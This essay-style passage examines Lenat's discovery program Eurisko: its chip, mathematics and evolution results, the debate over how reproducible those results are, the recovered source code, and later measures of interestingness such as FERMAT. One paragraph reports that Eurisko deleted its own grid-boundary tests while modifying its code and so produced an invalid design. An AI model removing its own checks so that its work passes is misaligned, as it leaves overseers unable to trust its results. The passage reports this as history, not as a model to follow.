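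The second experiment generated tile devices with little guidance, taking 0.9 seconds for each. Even a block of 3 × 3 × 3 tiles with two silicon layers and one metal layer has about 200 billion arrangements, which would take one machine more than 5,000 years to work through. After thousands of hours, the three men put the share of good devices below one in a billion. They must have estimated this figure rather than counted directly, since a billion devices would have taken 250,000 hours.

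Eurisko did produce one odd design, a very small flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit). The researchers built a model from ceramic shower tiles and saw that the design did not work as drawn. While modifying its own code, Eurisko had removed the tests that kept it within the edges of the grid, so it treated the grid's two ends as joined, with one of them upside down. The device would work on a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, but was not worth manufacturing.

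For the third experiment, Eurisko used about a hundred heuristics, including general ones from its other subjects. Eurisko now took about 30 seconds per device, but six of the first twelve were exceptionally valuable. All six came from a rule that made things more symmetrical. The rule took an ordinary switch with metal above the channel and added metal below it. Another variation was the basis of a circuit that Gibbons had already invented and built.

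The twelfth device was the most important. It has a channel tile in the center, n-doped tiles on two opposite sides, p-doped tiles on the other two, and metal above and below. If either metal tile is high, the n-doped tiles connect, which computes OR. If either is low, the p-doped tiles connect, which computes NAND (true unless both inputs are true). The device can compute both at once, with electrons and holes crossing in the same channel. Copies can share tiles side by side and in stacks, so a large array needs only one tile of each kind per device.

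Gibbons fabricated the device in April 1982. This is the strongest evidence for any of Eurisko's designs, because it did not depend on the program's simulator. Lenat described the first larger design based on the device as extremely small and fast but difficult to fabricate. Humans again contributed a great deal. The three men chose the tile model and found several other devices by hand while working out how to describe the problem to a computer.

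It is unclear how much the heuristics improved the search, because the published figures differ. The 1982 article says that they raised the share of valuable devices from one in 10,000 to one in 10, but earlier in the same article the unguided rate is below one in a billion. The 1983 article gives one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates. At 30 seconds per candidate, finding one device at that rate would take a little over four hours. An unguided search, at 0.9 seconds per candidate and one device in 10,000, would take two and a half. So the heuristics saved time if the guided rate was one in 10 or the unguided rate one in a billion, but not if the rates were one in 500 and one in 10,000. The figure of one in 10 may reflect a lucky start.

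### Mathematics

For mathematics, Lenat gave Eurisko the set theory concepts that AM had started with and about fifty heuristics that covered most of AM's. Eurisko repeated many of AM's results. Lenat then improved some of them by hand, for instance by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one, and kept them for later runs.

Starting from about 200 mathematical concepts, Eurisko considered another 1,000 in some 500 hours. It rated 200 of these interesting, and a person later agreed. They included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. Eurisko's hit rate was a modest 20%. According to Johnson, AM's hit rate had fallen from 62.5% to less than 10% as it ran out of ideas.

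One new heuristic was that if you will need a function's inverse even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute that inverse. Eurisko drew this from cases such as multiplication, which is fast, while its inverse, finding every factorization of a number, is slow. Three of the new slots handled a common problem, in which a newly defined function turns out to be constant, to return its input unchanged, or to be the same as the function it came from.

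Other new rules came from a general heuristic about what happens when two slots of a unit hold the same value. When Eurisko applied this heuristic to the unit for functions, it suggested looking for inputs that a function leaves unchanged, a standard idea in mathematics. The heuristic also led Eurisko to rediscover AM's rule of giving a function the same input twice.

None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. This was a serious shortfall, because Lenat had blamed AM's decline on the lack of such rules. He suggested that mathematicians had left little for a program to find by simple induction and analogy, or that he had organized the subject too rigidly and traditionally.

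### Where the method works

Eurisko found less in the remaining subjects. In a simulation of evolution, it identified which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and made them together in later generations. One descendant gained thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears at once. Evolution was rapid with such rules and almost stopped without them. Eurisko also adapted general strategies such as the feint and the trap to the board game Go, but never played it well.

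Lenat used this experience to draw up criteria for a suitable subject. People should have explored it as little as possible, because a program has the best chance of discovering something where little work has been done. Well-studied subjects also come with good notation, which can make discovery look easier than it is. Lenat now thought AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because he had given it the "bag", a collection that allows repeats and is the natural way to represent the inputs to addition.

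The program must also be able to run its own experiments, which limits what it can find. Given a simulator based on Newton's physics, it might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. This was not a problem in TCS, because the rulebook fully defined the game. In chip design, the tile model was only an approximation, so someone had to build the devices to test them.

A subject suited to Eurisko should have too many possibilities for a person to search exhaustively, but good results must not be too rare. One in 500 was about right for chips, while one in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s. The subject should also have many kinds of objects and operations, and plenty of heuristics for generating, rejecting and rating candidates. An exact method may exist for one or two of these three tasks, but not for all of them. The notation must suit the operators that alter it, which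 Lenat considered even more necessary than finding new heuristics. A subject that meets these conditions to an extreme degree has no human experts, so any useful heuristic the program finds there is new.

TCS and three-dimensional chips fit Lenat's criteria best, and Eurisko had also done best in those two areas. Lenat acknowledged that the argument was circular, because he had derived the criteria from those results. He said that only further work, in both new and existing subjects, could test them.

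## How far can Eurisko's reported results be checked?

Lenat did not publish Eurisko's code, so in the 1980s anyone outside his circle who wanted to do that further work had to start from his articles. Two critics had already had trouble working out from his thesis exactly how AM operated.

### The dispute over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, complained that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left later researchers nothing stable to build on. They used AM as their example, finding its performance impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure". They asked, for instance, how the program stored and called the rules that suggested new tasks, and how a rule could have a condition beginning "After trying to...", which makes sense only if AM kept a record of what it had just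 tried.

Lenat saw the critics' article before it was published and drafted a reply in October 1982. He strongly agreed with its moral and wished only that they had examined someone else's program. Most of their smaller questions had simple answers. AM kept its task-suggesting rules in one long list and ran them all whenever the top priority on the agenda fell below a slowly changing threshold. It went through the rules for each task twice and kept a detailed trace, so a rule could check whether the others had found anything. Where the thesis was vague, the critics had often guessed correctly, which Lenat took as a sign that the thesis hadn't been too sloppy.

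Some of Lenat's other answers made AM's results harder to check. The thesis lists 243 rules, but Lenat had often coded several of them as one, so the program itself had about 150, some of them very big. To find out what one of the 243 contributed, an experimenter might first have had to separate it from the others it was coded with. Lenat insisted that the main loop worked as he had reported, but wrote that he had not described the rules in enough detail. That is a large concession, because the rules were AM's only source of tasks.

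He also said that AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming, and that writing and testing tiny Lisp programs was a fundamental source of its power. He now regretted calling some of the code for this a "hack" in the thesis. He said he had meant knowledge about writing Interlisp that was not specific to mathematics or to AM's results. Outsiders could not check this claim without the code.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and Brown built on the same idea, arguing that AM had succeeded because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics. A longer version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1984, directly after the critique. Lenat and Brown also asked where the meaning of a machine's discoveries resides. CANONIZE is a good example, because it was Lenat who gave its lists of Ts a meaning by naming them Numbers.

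The critics mainly demanded more scientific standards of reporting, and Lenat wrote in his draft that he would not tackle this demand at all. Haase thought their criticisms were careful, but suggested that they might be the kind theorists make of experimentalists. This defense of Lenat would be stronger if he had run more of the obvious experiments.

### The missing comparisons

Lenat did run some of these tests on AM. He scrambled its priorities and removed or added starting concepts. *Results* (1976), a version of his thesis chapter on these tests, also has a section on tampering with the heuristics. But Lenat put off systematic tests of the heuristics until AM was more capable. He expected to learn little from them, since he had added some heuristics to fix particular problems and AM had never used others. He therefore credited AM's success to a set of heuristics without having measured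 their effect by removing them.

Dietterich (1987), in a message to an AI mailing list titled *Lenat's AM program*, counted three explanations Lenat had given for AM's successes and failures. Nobody had tested any of them rigorously. The first was the heuristics, and the second was the fit between Lisp and mathematics. The third, published in 1987 with Edward Feigenbaum, was that such programs lacked a huge stock of common knowledge.

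Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, favored a fourth explanation, that AM's operators for creating concepts may have produced a space so dense in interesting mathematics that the heuristics hardly mattered. A brute-force search would then need only polynomially more computation than a guided one, meaning that the extra work would grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, not exponentially. Some evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators found addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms by brute force, without altering the internal code of the starting concepts. Dietterich also maintained that AM very rarely used mutation operators, which, if true, undermines the Lisp account.

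Shen's list does not include primes or unique factorization, so AM's heuristics may still have mattered for its best results. Lenat's own tests do not settle the question. AM ran at least a hundred times slower when he removed nearly all guidance from the agenda, but one slowdown of that size is compatible with either kind of growth.

Eurisko was examined even less in this way. To test whether its learned heuristics helped in fleet design, Lenat could have run the program twice from the same starting fleet for the same number of hours, once with those heuristics and once with only the ones he had typed in. A third run without his morning culls would have tested his own contribution, which he could only estimate when he split the credit 60/40. He reported none of these runs. In chip design he compared using about a hundred heuristics with using almost no guidance, which does not separate the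 effect of the program's rules from that of the researchers' rules. The simulation of evolution came closer to testing the learned rules, since progress almost stopped without them, but it was a minor part of the work.

Derek Sleeman heard Lenat describe Eurisko in a talk in May 1983 but was still unsure how the program judged its rules. He wrote to ask Lenat how it assigned credit and blame, which he called "clearly critical". He also doubted that adding slots counted as progress on the problem of changing a representation.

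How much Eurisko changed itself also depends on the date. Russell Greiner, who had helped Lenat build RLL, described the program in *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), a paper from March 1981 that was never submitted for publication. He wrote that the user was then making almost all of the significant changes to the system, although the team expected Eurisko to start improving itself soon. Much of the draft is a conversation that Greiner labels imaginary, in which Eurisko learns chip design from a user and derives rules such as "Fix the locations of the biggest objects first". The section on how introspection improves the program is a one-line reminder to write it, and another reminder stands where real examples of heuristics should be.

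The fleet runs began about three months later, so Greiner's draft does not contradict them. Greiner was also writing about changes to how the system worked, which are harder to make than new rules about spaceships. But if the draft is accurate, most of the self-modification that Lenat reported in 1982 and 1983 was recent, and there had been little time to see whether it would last.

### Rebuilding the program from the articles

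Haase came closer to an independent test than the critics did. Before designing Cyrano, he wrote a prototype, CYRANO-0, almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko. He replaced RLL with ARLO, a similar language of his own. The descriptions were therefore good enough for a skilled programmer to build something from them. Writing the prototype also led Haase to the idea that a discovery program must be able to work on its own products.

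Cyrano was only a partial reimplementation of Eurisko, and Haase's 1987 paper reports no fleets, chips or hit rates to compare with Lenat's. Haase then gave up self-describing languages like Eurisko's, which he called "No Good" in the title of a memo, and rebuilt Cyrano around a system of types. The new version therefore could not test Eurisko's method of inventing slots. It was also not advanced enough to show how a program should discard unpromising concepts, which was one function of Worth in Eurisko.

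### The recovered code

In his thesis, Lenat named the four files that made up AM and advised anyone who wanted to steal the program to take all of them. He was much more protective of Eurisko. In later decades Lenat, who died in August 2023, said he had kept no copy of either program.

That November, while chatting online about the contrast, a programmer known as White_Flame looked up the passage in the thesis and searched for the file names. White_Flame found the files in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's public archive of files from the Stanford AI Laboratory. They included AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, earlier searches had missed them because a password protected Lenat's files until his death.

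The AM files are not a clean copy of the thesis program. Someone had split one of the four files in two, and another is much newer than the rest. White_Flame suggests in the notes to the collection, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, that an older copy of the newer file might be needed.

Eurisko's code was in better shape. Another user, seveno4, ran it "with almost no changes" in Medley, a version of Interlisp for modern computers, and shared a copy of the source with instructions for compiling and loading it. Some readers had come to doubt that Eurisko ever worked as reported, and the recovered code shows at least that Lenat was describing a real program.

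The recovered program does not yet confirm Lenat's results. He ran the 1981 fleet experiments on Xerox workstations, but the surviving files come from the laboratory's archive. White_Flame thought the code might be complete but did not establish whether it matches the version that ran on the Xerox machines, or whether the rules Eurisko learned there have survived, so the final Xerox version must be considered unaccounted for. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run in which the recovered program designs a winning fleet, finds one of the chip devices or reproduces a published hit rate.

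A modern machine could quickly repeat the 1,300 hours of computing that Eurisko spent on fleets in the early 1980s, so computing time is no longer the obstacle. Lenat's morning culls are harder to reproduce, but a run without them would at least provide one of the missing comparisons.

### Learning rules and improving the learner

Eurisko kept a high reputation during the decades when nobody could inspect it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called it possibly "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built" in his blog post *...Recursion, Magic* (25 November 2008), though he said his knowledge was not exhaustive. A reader who quoted the line in the comments left out that caveat.

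Yudkowsky's main point was that Eurisko had stalled. He compared it with an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster and can also be run on itself. Suppose the compiler makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find proportionally more improvements. Its speed rises to 1.2 times the original, then 1.24, then 1.248. In general, if each gain produces a further gain k times as large, the total is

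1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

for any k below 1. With k = 0.2 the compiler never gets beyond 1.25 times its original speed. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko had a similar problem. It could modify even the rules that modified rules, but its changes were either blind or followed simple procedures, so they led to too few new improvements. He added that Lenat had helped to prune the heuristics and still couldn't push the program any further.

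"Self-improving" can mean two things. A program can learn better rules for a subject, as Eurisko did for designing fleets, and its tournament victories are good evidence that some of those rules worked. A program can also get better at learning, so that its earlier discoveries help it make later ones faster.

The best evidence that Eurisko became a better learner comes from an experiment in which Lenat restarted it with the four best rules from an earlier run. It then found promising heuristics nearly four times as fast, although on a problem it had already seen. A third run, starting with the best rules from the second, could have shown whether the gains continued or faded, as they do when a compiler repeatedly optimizes itself. Lenat did not report one, and Eurisko's changes to its own control code always caused bugs. It is fair to call the design sophisticated because it opened so much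 of the program to change, but Lenat measured only one round of improvement in the learner.

Yudkowsky's judgment also dates from 2008. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) cites a later system, DreamCoder, which solves programming tasks, adds recurring fragments of its solutions to a library of reusable functions, and uses that library in later tasks. DreamCoder is given a fixed range of tasks and a way to score them, so it is much easier to measure whether the library helps.

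### Testing a measure of interest

Cao and Yang also propose a way to tell whether a new concept is worth having. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within its search budget, and L′(f) the same length once the concept is available. If the concept itself takes length c to describe, it pays for itself when

c + ΣL′(f) < ΣL(f),

where each sum covers a whole family of tasks. They also require that the concept bring some previously unsolvable tasks within the budget. One could apply the same test to a heuristic, with running time in place of length. It would still miss a concept that only becomes valuable in tasks nobody has thought of yet, a difficulty that Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. Eurisko's Worth had the same weakness, since it rewarded rules for discoveries they had already made.

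*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a controlled test of such scores. It introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program uses fixed rules to create definitions and conjectures, then passes the conjectures to an automatic prover. A separate function scores how interesting each item is, and these scores guide what the program does next. Lenat wrote AM's scoring rules, whereas here a search process writes the scoring function.

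In this process, called EvoAbstract, a small language model writes new scoring functions by varying the best ones so far. Every eight rounds, it also extracts useful pieces of code for later functions to reuse. To judge a function, the researchers let it guide FERMAT in 60-second runs and counted how many items the program found from a list they had drawn up in advance. The number theory list had 180 items, taken from a textbook, and the finite fields list had 67.

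The researchers compared EvoAbstract with random choice, with scoring functions that people had written for an earlier program, and with functions that the language model GPT-4o wrote in one attempt. They also ran an ablation, the same search without the reusable pieces, which is essentially an existing method called FunSearch. The table gives the average number of listed items found from three sets of starting concepts.

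| Scoring function | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best hand-written function (favors simple constructions) | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch (no reusable pieces) | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolutionary search clearly helped, most of all in arithmetic, where it more than doubled the best hand-written score. The reusable pieces, the paper's new idea, did not clearly help. FunSearch scored higher than EvoAbstract from two of the three starting points. EvoAbstract led by 1.57 items in arithmetic, but its results there had a standard deviation of 10.5 over only four runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the pieces sped up the search at first but later kept it to familiar patterns. Without the ablation,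 readers could easily have credited the pieces with the whole improvement, much as readers of Lenat's articles could credit Eurisko's victories to its learned heuristics.

The list also limits what the experiment can show. Because it contains only known mathematics, a function scores points for leading the program to rediscover things, as AM did, but none for leading it to a new concept, however important.
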